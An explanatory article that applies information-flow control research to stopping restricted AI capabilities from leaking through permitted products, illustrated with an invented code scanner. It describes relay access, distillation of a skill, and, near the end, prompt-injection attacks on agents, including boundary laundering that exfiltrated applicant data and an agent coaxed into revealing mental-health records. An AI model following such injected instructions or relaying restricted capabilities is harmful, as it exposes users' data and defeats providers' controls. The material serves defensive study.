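# Preventing restricted AI capabilities from leaking through the outputs of permitted products

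## What it means to keep a capability restricted

A company that runs an AI model can choose who uses it. Some capabilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, are useful enough to attackers that the company or the law reserves them for approved customers. Parts of biology and chemistry raise the same worry. But approved customers usually build products with the model and sell them to people nobody has vetted. It is hard to work out how much of a restricted capability those people can get through the products, and what could limit it.

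Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem since the early 1970s, which is how a program can compute with a secret without revealing it. Their field, information-flow control, develops rules that limit where information may go after someone has read it, and ways to enforce those rules. They developed the theory for stored data such as files and passwords, so it needs some adjustment before it applies to a skill.

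### An invented example: the code scanner

Suppose an AI company has a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in source code. The company keeps the model off general sale and approves a few dozen organisations to use it, including a small security firm. The firm builds a code scanner that anyone with a credit card can use. When a customer uploads a program, the firm's servers send the code to the restricted model and rework its answer into a report that lists each flaw, its line number and a suggested fix.

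The AI company is the provider, which runs the model and decides who may use it. The restricted capability is the model's skill at finding flaws. The firm is a permitted user, and its scanner is a permitted product. A permitted product is a service or artefact that a permitted user makes with the restricted capability and offers to others. An outside user is anyone who sees the scanner's reports but isn't approved to use the model behind them. This could be a shopkeeper checking their own website or a thief looking for flaws in it. Real providers run models on roughly these terms, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos.

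The firm uses the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's and get answers back, so the firm never holds a copy of the model. Two kinds of training also matter later. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes what the model does well. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires the other's skills.

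An outside user might get three different things out of the scanner, and it's easy to run them together.

One way a restricted capability can leak is through use of the model itself. Suppose the upload page has a box for comments to the analyst, and the firm's software passes those comments to the model with the code. An outside user can then type an unrelated request into the box and may get it answered. This is relay access, the use of a restricted model by sending requests through someone else's permitted account or product. It lasts only as long as the connection, so the outside user loses access if the firm removes the box or the provider closes the firm's account.

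Another is the knowledge in the answers. A report that describes a flaw in widely used software gives its reader a fact that stays useful after the account closes. The gain is narrow, because learning of one flaw in one program doesn't make someone better at finding the next.

The last is a copy of the skill, which an outside user could make by collecting many reports, pairing each with the scanned code, and training another model on the pairs. If the training works, the new model can find flaws in code the scanner never processed, and the provider can't stop its use by closing the user's account.

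A change to the product can affect each of these gains differently. If the firm cut its report down to "flaws found" or "no flaws found", the scanner would be nearly useless for relaying requests and its output would be poor training material, but a thief would still learn which websites to examine more closely.

### Permission to read and what happens afterwards

The provider's approval of the firm is a case of access control, the ordinary computer security practice of setting rules for who may open a file or call a service. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of three decades of research, points out that access control "does not control how the data is used" once a program has read it. To protect a secret with access control alone, its owner would have to admit only programs that will never pass the secret on, and identifying those programs already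 requires an analysis of information flow. Encryption has the same limitation, since it protects a message in transit but doesn't control what the recipient does after decrypting it.

Even careful vetting of the firm's staff, premises and stated purpose does not restrict the reports. The provider can write conditions into a contract, but that leaves open how anyone would enforce them.

Restricting a capability usually doesn't change the model itself. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) observe in *No More, No Less* that providers generally serve all users and requests from identical weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour). Output filters leave the capability in the model, so repeated attempts may still elicit it.

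*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic statement of the problem. It describes a customer who gives private data to a service program written by someone else. The computer can stop the service from opening any file the customer hasn't shared, but it's much harder to stop it from passing the shared data to the service's owner. Lampson named this the confinement problem, and noted that a leak generally leaves no trace, whereas a service that computes wrong answers leaves those answers as evidence.

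Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as the service writing the data to a file in its owner's directory, and moves on to less obvious ones. The service could encode data in the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. It could use file locks on a system where nobody can write to a file while another program reads it. The service opens a file or leaves it closed, the owner tries to write to it, and success or failure conveys one bit. The service could also vary how heavily it loads the machine while a program belonging to the owner measures the machine's speed. That signal is noisy, but if the load has any effect on speed, suitable coding gets the data through reliably, though the rate may be very low.

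Lampson sorted these leaks into storage channels (such as files), legitimate channels (such as the bill) and covert channels, which were not intended to carry information at all. Total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program, would stop the leaks, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical". A milder rule, masking, requires the customer to determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. With a published price list, for example, the customer can work out the correct bill in advance, so the owner learns nothing new from it. A less demanding option, for a customer willing to accept some leakage, is to limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

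The scanner's report is also a legitimate channel, but unlike the bill, which is a by-product that can be squeezed down to a few bits with little loss, the report is what the firm sells. Masking it would mean that the outside user could already work out everything in it without the restricted model, and nobody would pay for that. Lecture notes from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply to Lampson by Steven Lipner, who concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, while closing covert channels carried an unreasonable performance penalty. For a capability behind a product, the reverse seems to be true, because closing the legitimate channel would remove the product's value.

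Covert channels remain, though, and language models appear to have plenty of them. Sabelfeld and Myers list one kind, the probabilistic channel, in which a secret changes the probabilities of what an observer sees. They warn that it is dangerous when an attacker can run the same computation repeatedly, as a public product allows. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write a story. A second model then had to pick the secret from two options. The word never appeared in a story, but all five frontier models leaked it through topic, imagery and setting, with detection rates as high as 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models told to hide the word steered away from it, and the second model could detect that too. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models reused a few stock jokes whatever the secret was. *Inadvertent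 Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in routine outputs from models that correctly refuse to reveal a secret.

These experiments concern a secret placed in the model's instructions, so they apply to the scanner only indirectly. They suggest the firm would struggle to hide which model it uses, or any confidential instructions it gives that model. They don't show that a skill can leak through word choice. An outside user who wants the benefit of the skill doesn't need a hidden signal, because the scanner's report states the flaw in plain words.

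### Labels that follow the data

If the trouble starts after reading, one remedy is to make the restriction travel with the data. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave this idea its standard form. Every file, variable or user gets a security class, nowadays more often called a label: a mark on data that says who may receive it and anything derived from it. The model then needs two more parts. One is a flow relation, written A → B, which says that information of class A may move into class B. The other is a combining operator, ⊕, which gives the class of a result computed from several inputs. If a program computes a value from a and b and puts it in c, the operation is secure only if

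class(a) ⊕ class(b) → class(c).

The smallest useful system has two classes, confidential and unconfidential, and prohibits anything confidential from flowing into an unconfidential place. Denning gives a richer example with medical, financial and criminal records. A result that draws on medical and financial records carries both labels and may go only to places cleared for both. With this ordering, the classes form a lattice, meaning that any two classes have a lowest class above them both and a highest class below them both. Every combination of inputs therefore has a definite label, however long the chain of computation.

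Labels also have to cover information that moves without being copied. For example, if b starts out nonzero, anyone who reads b after the instruction "if a = 0 then b := 0" can tell whether a was zero, even if the program left b unchanged. Denning calls this an implicit flow. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning turned the rules into a check that a compiler can run before the program runs, to prove that supposedly nonconfidential results don't depend on confidential inputs. Denning's 1976 model excludes covert channels such as system load.

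In the scanner, the customer's code has the label "customer" and the model's answer has the label "restricted". The report draws on both, so it has both labels. The outside user has clearance only for "customer", so the rule blocks the report. It blocks even a report that lists no flaws, because that result also depends on the model's answer. If the firm tried to get around this by e-mailing customers only when the model finds a flaw, the absence of an e-mail would still reveal the model's answer, which is an implicit flow.

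Security engineers met this difficulty long before AI. Sabelfeld and Myers describe "label creep", in which labels become more restrictive as a program runs and rarely loosen, until most results are labeled too sensitive for the people meant to use them. In practice, any working system needs declassification, which means deliberately releasing information, under set rules, that a label would otherwise restrict.

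### Noninterference

A label is a mechanism, and the usual standard for what a perfect mechanism would achieve is noninterference, which comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). SRI, where they worked, explains that one party is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

The original definition treats a computer as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. Write w for a sequence of commands, and wᵤ for what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Let G be the group whose activity should stay hidden, and let P(w) be the same sequence with every command from G deleted. Then G does not interfere with a second group of users if, for every w and every u in the second group,

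wᵤ = P(w)ᵤ.

In other words, the second group sees what it would have seen had G never touched the machine. (Goguen and Meseguer also use the word "capability", but for them it means an entry in a table of permissions and has nothing to do with skill.)

For a program with a secret input there is a handier version, which Sabelfeld and Myers set out. Run the program twice. Keep the public input the same and change only the secret. If an observer of the public output can never tell the two runs apart, whatever the secrets were, the program is noninterfering. Write C(h, l) for the public output of program C when the secret input is h and the public input is l. The condition is

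C(h₁, l) = C(h₂, l) for all h₁, h₂ and l.

A program that copies h into its public output fails, as does one that reveals only whether h is odd or even. A program that overwrites h with a public value passes. For programs that involve chance, as language models normally do, a suitable version of the test requires each possible output to have the same probability in both runs.

Because the definition compares pairs of runs, an auditor can't establish from a scanner report alone that the restricted model didn't affect it. The auditor also has to know what the report would have been without that model.

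### What zero leakage would cost

In the scanner, let the "secret" be the choice of model. The firm can use the restricted model, r, or the best model on public sale, p. Write x for whatever an outside user submits, and S(m, x) for everything that comes back when the firm uses model m. Noninterference then means

S(r, x) = S(p, x) for every x.

Let V be any measure of how good a response is for the person who gets it. If nothing leaks through the outputs, the two responses are identical and score the same on V, so the restricted model has not improved anything that outside users receive. Conversely, if even one customer gets a better report because of the restricted model, the two responses differ for that customer's code, and noninterference fails.

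This is a deduction from the definition, and it's only as good as its assumptions:

- "Everything that comes back" has to be taken literally. It includes the time the report takes and the price on the invoice. If the restricted model lets the firm halve its prices, the lower price is itself a difference that outside users can see.
- The measure V may depend only on what the user submits and receives. A customer who values the mere thought of a restricted model at work is outside the argument.
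- The comparison is with a scanner built on the public model. If the firm would otherwise have sold no scanner at all, the baseline is no report.
- Where chance plays a part, "identical" means that the probabilities are identical, and V stands for average value.

Relaxing the requirement slightly doesn't help the product much. Suppose that, for every upload, the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the two versions of the scanner. Then, on any scale of value from 0 to 1, the restricted model raises the average value of a response by at most ε. If ε is one in a thousand, customers gain at most a thousandth of that scale per scan on average. That could still be worth having if one of the rare different reports catches a disastrous flaw, but a thief would want that report too.

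The firm still gets some benefits internally. Its staff can use the restricted model to test the firm's own software, defend its network and train new analysts. Customers may gain indirectly, because their uploaded code is safer on a well-defended server, although nothing they receive has changed. The firm can also save on labour, provided it keeps the savings as profit. These benefits might be most of what a bank wants if it would use the model only to secure its own systems, but they are very little for a company whose business is selling reports.

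Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, call noninterference "highly studied but too simple", because real systems have to release some information in a controlled way. A password checker, for example, has to tell people whether they got in. Gouni, Pfenning and Aldrich (2026), in *The Duality of Information Flow*, report a long-held view that nearly all practical programs violate noninterference in doing their job, though the type system they propose aims to reconcile controlled release with the full condition.

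A useful scanner can fail noninterference without giving away the restricted capability. Failing means only that some output differs, and the difference may be one sentence about one flaw in the customer's own program, which is far less than a general skill at finding flaws. Noninterference counts both as failures. If the provider tolerates some differences, someone could still infer unauthorised information from authorised information, a case Goguen and Meseguer expressly left out. An attacker who does this, using answers that each break no rule, is an inferential adversary.

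### How a skill differs from a stored secret

A leaked password is exposed all at once, and its owner can only change it. A capability is better thought of as a function that takes an input and produces an answer, and people can query it indefinitely. Each scanner report reveals the function's answer for one program. Even ten thousand reports leave the next program unexamined, unless someone generalises from them, which is the aim of distillation. A provider who discovers relay access is therefore in a better position than the owner of a stolen password, because closing the account stops all further answers, though it can't recover those already given.

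This makes "unavailable" harder to define for a skill than for a file. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) tries to apply Denning's lattice to skills. A single set of weights serves everyone, but the provider turns parts of the computation down by different amounts for different users. A user under two restrictions gets the lower setting at every point, and users who pool their outputs have every capability that any of them is permitted. A subject counts as unavailable when the model's average score on test questions about it is close to the score expected from guessing. This standard is much weaker than noninterference, since it concerns an average over a chosen set of questions and assumes that users can only send queries. The paper leaves a worst-case guarantee as an open problem.

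The results on a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, are mixed. On questions that were not used to choose the settings, combining restrictions tended to strengthen the suppression but could also damage harmless abilities. For cybersecurity, the subject relevant to the scanner, the selected setting produced no suppression on those questions.

Even a perfect version would not affect the scanner. The security condition covers a group of cooperating users only for subjects denied to every member. The firm has full permission and pools its outputs with its customers' by selling them reports, so the condition does not cover the group they form.

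The other difference is that people can obtain a skill without a leak. If a stranger types in a long random password, we can safely assume it leaked. But a rival company that releases an equally good scanner may have copied the restricted model or trained a good model of its own, and we can't tell which from the scanner's quality. Rauba and colleagues grant that the dangerous information a model can give clearly exists elsewhere too. They see the risk in how easily a model can explain it to someone without the training that was once necessary.

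As the public model, p, improves, S(p, x) may come to match S(r, x), so a scanner that fails the noninterference test one year could pass it the next without the firm changing its code. By then the provider would be restricting a capability that anyone could buy.

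## How a password checker shows the rules and limits of deliberate release

A product built on a restricted model is only useful if it releases something that depends on that model, so the provider needs rules for which releases to allow. Computer scientists worked out many of these rules on a smaller program, the password checker, which compares a guess with a stored password and replies yes or no. Either reply reveals something about the password, since a "yes" confirms it and a "no" rules out one candidate. Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, conclude that if some leakage is unavoidable, the important question is how much a program leaks.

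Noninterference forbids both replies, because each depends on the password. The checker therefore needs declassification.

### Four questions about a release

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the many proposed rules by what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

The checker releases whether the guess equals the password. Sabelfeld and Sands describe such a release by grouping together the secrets that an observer can't tell apart. Before anyone guesses, all 10,000 four-digit PINs are in one group. A guess of 4071 splits them into two groups, one containing only 4071 and the other containing the remaining 9,999 PINs. The program satisfies the rule if its reply is the same for any two PINs in the same group.

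This works for one guess but not for general permission to guess. For any two PINs, some guess will tell them apart, so a rule based only on what people could eventually learn treats permission to test guesses as equivalent to permission to read the PIN, even though testing guesses is much slower. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss one proposal that distinguishes the two cases, but they find it unclear what the proposal guarantees in general.

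Who controls a release matters even when a rule limits its size. Suppose a shop may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase, for its records. If an attacker can choose which four, a few purchases reveal the whole number, even though each purchase follows the rule. In the password checker, the system's owner decides whether to allow checking, but the person using it chooses the guess.

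A password checker should release information only at the step that compares the guess with the stored password and replies. An error message that included the stored password would break this rule. Some rules about where release may happen name the lines of code that may release information. Others require all secret information to pass through an intermediate security level before it becomes public.

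Rules about when information may be released can require an event to happen first, such as a payment. They can also require that learning the whole secret takes an impractical amount of work, or that a leak is very improbable. An attacker may need up to 10ⁿ − 1 guesses to be certain of an n-digit PIN, so each extra digit multiplies the work by about ten. Many systems also lock the account after a few wrong guesses.

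A rule can answer one question about release well and still leave a gap in another. Systems usually store a hash of the password, which is a scrambled value that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose the rule about "what" allows the program to publish the hash, and no other password has the same hash. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that one well-known definition then also accepts a program that publishes the password itself, because the hash already determines the password in principle. The definition does not account for how hard the hash is to reverse. Reversing it is hard for a long random password, but an attacker can find a four-digit PIN by hashing all 10,000 possibilities and comparing the results.

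Rules about where and when a program may release a secret are also harder to check one component at a time. *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (Menz, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that copies a secret to a public place whenever it runs. Several earlier definitions count the unused function as secure because it hasn't done anything yet, and they also count a plain number as secure. But running the function on the number leaks the secret, so two "secure" parts make an insecure program. Under definitions like these, a software library's developer can't certify it once for everybody, and every firm that uses the library has to check its whole program again. The paper offers a definition under which secure parts combine into a secure whole.

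The firm that sells the code scanner would have to answer the same four questions. It might release each flaw, its line number and a fix (what), let its own staff, not the customer, decide which fields appear (who), let only the report generator send anything out (where), and wait until the customer has shown they own the code (when).

### Whether an attacker can steer the release

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers addressed the "who" question in 2001 with a property called robust declassification. It requires that an active attacker, who interferes with the program, learn no more than a passive one, who only watches it.

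Kanniwadi and Myers give a very small program that fails this test:

p := u × s.

Here s is secret, p is public, and u starts at zero but can be changed by outsiders. Someone who only watches sees p = 0 and learns nothing, but someone who sets u to 1 can read s directly. If a program does have the property, a reviewer can work out what a passive observer would learn without having to imagine every possible attack.

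Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic show in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* how an attacker could use a password checker to learn other secrets. The checker hashes a password, compares it with a stored hash and releases the result. An attacker who can get the system to run these steps on other data, such as a colleague's salary, can have it hash the salary as if it were a password and then test guesses against that hash. Each reply is an ordinary password check, but together the replies reveal the salary. Security researchers call this laundering.

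They fix this by adding a second kind of label, for integrity, which records whether an untrusted person could have influenced a piece of data. The compiler then blocks the release of anything such a person could have influenced. It rejects the salary attack because the attacker's guess is untrusted.

Taken literally, this rule also prevents outsiders from logging in, because they type the login guesses. For cases like this, Myers and colleagues add endorsement, an explicit statement in the code that the program will accept an untrusted value for a particular purpose. They illustrate it with the game Battleship, in which players hide ships on a grid and take turns firing at squares. The opponent has to choose which square to fire at, so the program endorses that choice and then reveals whether the shot hit. They call the resulting guarantee qualified robustness. It is weaker because it lets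 outsiders influence the release, though only through endorsed values.

A code scanner is quite similar to Battleship. Customers have to choose which program to scan, as players choose where to fire, so the firm has to endorse their uploads. Adding a comment box that passes requests to the model gives customers much more control, because they can choose the task as well as the code. But even without the comment box, the design doesn't guarantee any limit on what customers learn through the choice the firm has endorsed, just as a Battleship player with unlimited shots would eventually map the whole grid.

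Researchers were still working on the definition of robust declassification in 2026. Lecture notes from the University of Oregon explain that a test of noninterference compares two runs of a program, while a test of robust declassification compares four. The four runs come from trying two different secrets under each of two attacks. Kanniwadi and Myers point out a difficulty with this, using a program with a secret s that is either true or false:

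if s then p := u₁ else p := 1 − u₂.

Both u₁ and u₂ start at zero, so a passive observer sees 0 if s is true and 1 if it is false, and learns the secret. An attacker who changes u₁ to 1 sees 1 in both cases and learns nothing. A simple four-run test still rejects the program because the interference changed what leaked, even though it only reduced the leak. Earlier definitions needed complicated extra conditions to exclude such "inept attackers".

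Kanniwadi and Myers instead require that for every active attacker there is some passive attacker who could produce the same observable behaviour, including everything the attacker learns. The program above passes, because someone who already knows s can imitate an attacker who has discarded that knowledge. Their definition also doesn't depend on where the programmer wrote "declassify". Some earlier definitions did, and could accept one program while rejecting another that no observer could tell apart from it. This seems helpful for a product built on a language model, since the model itself contains no line marked "declassify".

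Gouni and colleagues instead use one mark for data that a result depends on and another for data that it must not depend on. They prove that the two marks together allow controlled release while preserving full noninterference, and that a test of robustness then needs only two runs. This lets a programmer prove more about the rest of the software, but a stranger still learns just as much from the checker's reply.

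### How much one guess reveals

The size of the permitted leak remains to be measured. Quantitative information flow is the part of the field that measures leaks in bits. A uniformly random four-digit PIN makes a good example because the arithmetic is short.

The older measure uses Shannon entropy, which is the average uncertainty about an unknown value. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

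H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The leak is the uncertainty before the observation minus the average uncertainty after it. For the PIN, the starting uncertainty is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. When a program involves no chance and the secret is its only unknown input, the leak is equal to the entropy of its output. A single guess gets a "yes" with probability 0.0001, so it leaks

−0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0015 bits.

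This is tiny because the reply is nearly always "no", which leaves 9,999 candidates.

*Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides from Aarhus University, explains an alternative measure from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith. Vulnerability, V(X), is the probability that an attacker's best single guess at X is right. Min-entropy is log₂(1/V(X)), and the leak is the drop in min-entropy. One bit of leakage means that the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try has doubled. If every secret is equally likely and the program uses no randomness, the leak is log₂ of the number of possible outputs.

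The checker has two outputs, so one guess leaks 1 bit of min-entropy. Before the guess, the attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the PIN. Afterwards the chance is 2 in 10,000, because the attacker can name the guessed number if it was right and another candidate if it was wrong. After k different guesses there are k + 1 possible results, since the PIN is either one of the k numbers tried or none of them. The total leak is therefore log₂(k + 1) bits.

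| Different guesses | Shannon leak (bits) | Min-entropy leak (bits) | Chance of naming the PIN afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 1.0 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 2.0 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 1.01% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 10.01% |
| 5,000 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 50.01% |
| 9,999 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 100% |

The two measures agree once the attacker has made 9,999 guesses, since an attacker who fails every time knows that the PIN is the one number left. Before that they can differ widely. Shannon's measure is an average, so it gives a lucky guess very little weight. Min-entropy measures how many times the attacker's chance of knowing the PIN has doubled, whether from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 or from a half to certainty. By min-entropy, the first guess therefore leaks one bit, and the last 4,999 guesses in the table together leak only about one bit.

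Smith preferred min-entropy because Shannon's measure can rank programs in the wrong order. For example, one program reveals all of a random 64-bit secret if the secret is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. A second program always reveals the last nine bits. By Shannon's measure, the second program leaks more, 9 bits against about 8.2. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while the second leaves the attacker with a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing the rest. By min-entropy, the first program leaks about 61 bits, which describes the danger much better.

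Min-entropy has blind spots too, because no single number can show which of two programs is more dangerous in every situation. A program that always reveals everything except the last three bits also leaks 61 bits. An attacker who gets several guesses would prefer that program, because only eight possibilities remain. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the attacker knows when they have the full secret and can wait until then to guess.

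Whether a limit on guesses helps depends on what it applies to. If a bank locks an account after three wrong guesses, an attacker has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting into a given account. But an attacker who tries three guesses on each of 10,000 accounts will get into three of them on average. A provider that limits queries per account has the same problem if someone can open many accounts.

### From yes or no to written answers

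These counts also apply to AI products because they depend on how many different outputs an observer can receive. If a product can return only one of 16 fixed answers, each reply carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A refusal or an error message would count as a seventeenth answer.

Free text has far more room. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A report of 1,300 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to

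1,300 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 21,600 bits,

or as much as 5,400 of the fixed-choice answers. This is a ceiling, and sensible English uses only a small part of it, because nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish.

The count is useful even when the provider doesn't know what an attacker wants. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes a result known as the "miracle" theorem. It holds for any way of scoring an attacker's success in which the lowest score is zero. One output can multiply the attacker's expected score by at most the number of possible outputs. With 16 fixed answers, one reply can multiply it by at most 16, even if the model chooses its answers partly at random. For the 1,300-token report, the corresponding limit is 2 to the power of 21,600, which is too large to rule out anything in practice.

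The same reasoning gives a minimum for copying a skill. Treat the restricted model as an unknown function that could be any of N candidates. If each answer carries at most b bits, then m answers can distinguish at most 2ᵇᵐ candidates. To be sure of singling out the right one, the attacker therefore needs

m ≥ log₂(N) / b.

This is true even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose specifying the function exactly takes a million bits. An attacker then needs at least 250,000 fixed-choice answers, but as few as 47 full-length reports might be enough. The million is an invented figure, and N would be very hard to estimate for a real skill.

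The real number of queries can be far above this minimum. With 10,000 possible PINs, an attacker who could ask "is the PIN above 5,000?" and keep halving the range would need only 14 queries. The checker accepts only questions like "is it 4071?", so finding the PIN can take 9,999 queries, although each reply carries at most 1 bit in both cases. A provider can therefore slow an attacker by restricting the questions as well as the answers. A scanner that accepts any program gives its customers a very wide choice of questions.

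A limit on the number of outputs is also practical to check. Heusser and Malacaria found it infeasible to compute exact leakage for secrets of more than a few bits, so they checked instead whether a program can produce more than N different outputs as the secret changes. Their tool automatically searches for N + 1 secrets that all give different outputs. They ran it on four reported flaws in the Linux kernel and proved that the official patch stopped the leak for three of them. An AI product can enforce a similar limit more simply if the last step of its software discards any reply that isn't on the fixed list.

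The count has to include everything a customer can observe. Suppose a checker for four-digit PINs compares digits from left to right and stops at the first mismatch. It replies only yes or no, but the time it takes reveals how many leading digits were right. An attacker can then find the digits one at a time, in at most 40 guesses.

### What a bit count leaves out

A provider can't learn which bits are dangerous by counting them. About 20 bits are enough to identify the flawed line in a million-line program. Much of the rest of a 1,300-token report is explanation and phrasing that wouldn't help anyone break in. If the firm cut the report to just the line number, it would remove more than 99.9% of the capacity but still give a thief the most valuable part. One bit is enough for a thief who already has a working attack on a known flaw and only needs to learn whether a particular server still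 has that flaw.

The size of a leak also depends on what the attacker believed beforehand, which may be wrong. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, states that "defining the quantity of information flow is more difficult than it might seem." Suppose an attacker is 90% sure that a PIN is its owner's birth year and thinks all the other PINs are equally likely. The attacker's uncertainty is about 1.8 bits. If the attacker tries the birth year and it fails, the uncertainty rises to 13.3 bits. Subtracting the new uncertainty from the old gives a leak of minus 11.5 bits, although the attacker has learned something true and useful.

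Accurate prior knowledge makes an attacker's job easier. Heusser and Malacaria calculate that one guess at a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits by Shannon's measure. If the attacker has a candidate with an even chance of being right, one guess leaks one bit. *Tail exponents of conditional guesswork via the method of types* (2026) estimates how long a password must be when part of it has already leaked. In its example, some characters are more common than others, and the attacker sees about half of the password. The password then needs about 24 characters to limit the attacker's chance of guessing it in a small number of attempts to one in a million.

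An outside user who already has a good public model is in a similar position. N counts only the candidates that fit what the user already knows, and someone copying a skill may accept any function that works nearly as well as the original. Both facts reduce the number of answers the user needs. The same list of 16 fixed answers therefore gives less protection against copying as public models improve.

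## Tracking restricted outputs with labels in AI agents

A limit on reply size only helps if every reply passes through the point that enforces it, and newer AI products can send information out in many ways. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task by choosing actions, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, which ordinary software then carries out. Developers call these actions tools. Anything an agent reads could end up in anything it later sends.

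Since 2024, several research groups have used labels in agents to control where data goes. Much of this work aims to stop indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions that someone has hidden in an email or web page. The same methods could in principle track a restricted model's output through a product.

### Following one email through FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it is trusted. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece was.

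Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to her manager, Ben. The supplier addressed the email to both of them.

1. The mail tool fetches the email. Its readers are the supplier, Ana and Ben, and it counts as untrusted because an outsider wrote it.
2. This label is stricter than the label of the conversation so far, which contains only Ana's request. FIDES therefore stores the text in a variable, and the model that plans the work sees only the variable's name.
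3. The planning model asks a second, "quarantined" model to write the summary. The quarantined model can read the email but has no tools. Its summary gets the email's label and goes into another variable.
4. The planning model proposes sending that variable to Ben. It has never read the email, so the choice of action and recipient depends only on Ana's request and counts as trusted.
5. Ordinary code checks the proposal. Ben is on the list of readers, so the message goes out. If the supplier had written to Ana alone, the code would have blocked it.

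If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward Ana's mail to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. A hidden instruction could still make the model write an empty or misleading summary.

Sometimes the plan has to depend on what the email says, for example if Ana wants a calendar entry only when someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can then restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record this restriction in the label. A policy may allow such an answer even when the email is untrusted, because it gives an attacker at most one bit of influence. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature.

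They ran the tests on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings, and paired every task with every attack in its setting. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. FIDES with its policy checks switched off let through 21. With the checks on, none succeeded, but this was also true of a plain agent that tracked labels without hiding anything in variables. The advantage of hiding is that the agent can finish more of its work, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

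| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Full protection reduced task completion by about 34 percentage points. The policy was meant to block many of the lost tasks, such as reading a file and following the payment instructions in it. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the plain labelled agent grew from 8 points to 16.

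The guarantee covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not implicit flows, in which the agent's choice of actions reveals information, such as booking a specialist only if a test result is positive. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because full noninterference would rule out most useful sequences of actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that the guarantee is weakest where data and instructions are interchangeable, and that an agent's choices can leak data efficiently there.

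### CaMeL and the gap between agents

The CaMeL system also uses a planning model and a quarantined model. Its planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before either model reads the untrusted data. The data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add new steps. As the program runs, separate software tracks each value's origin and checks it against the policy before each tool call.

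Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked whether this still works when agents give each other tasks. They told a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted, but pasted it into a sentence asking a third agent to send it. The third agent treated the whole sentence as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering.

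Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, with the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the channels, though the drop was modest for the strongest of the five models they tried. They tested only whether attackers could change the agents' plans, and switched off the policies on who may receive which data.

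*AutoDojo* (2026) gives a rougher idea of how much CaMeL and a similar defence called DRIFT reduce the usefulness of fairly recent small models. In nine pairings of a model with one of these defences, agents completed between 26% and 67% of ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time.

### FlowSeal and the checker at the exit

Someone who wants information from an agent can often just ask for it, without hiding any instructions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, which is closer to the situation of a public product. In the paper's main example, Jane's agent holds three records about Mark's mental health, and Mark's former wife, Emily, wants them. Emily sets up a shared page of professional notes and asks the agent to fill in Jane's part. The agent mistakes this for routine teamwork and starts writing out the diagnoses.

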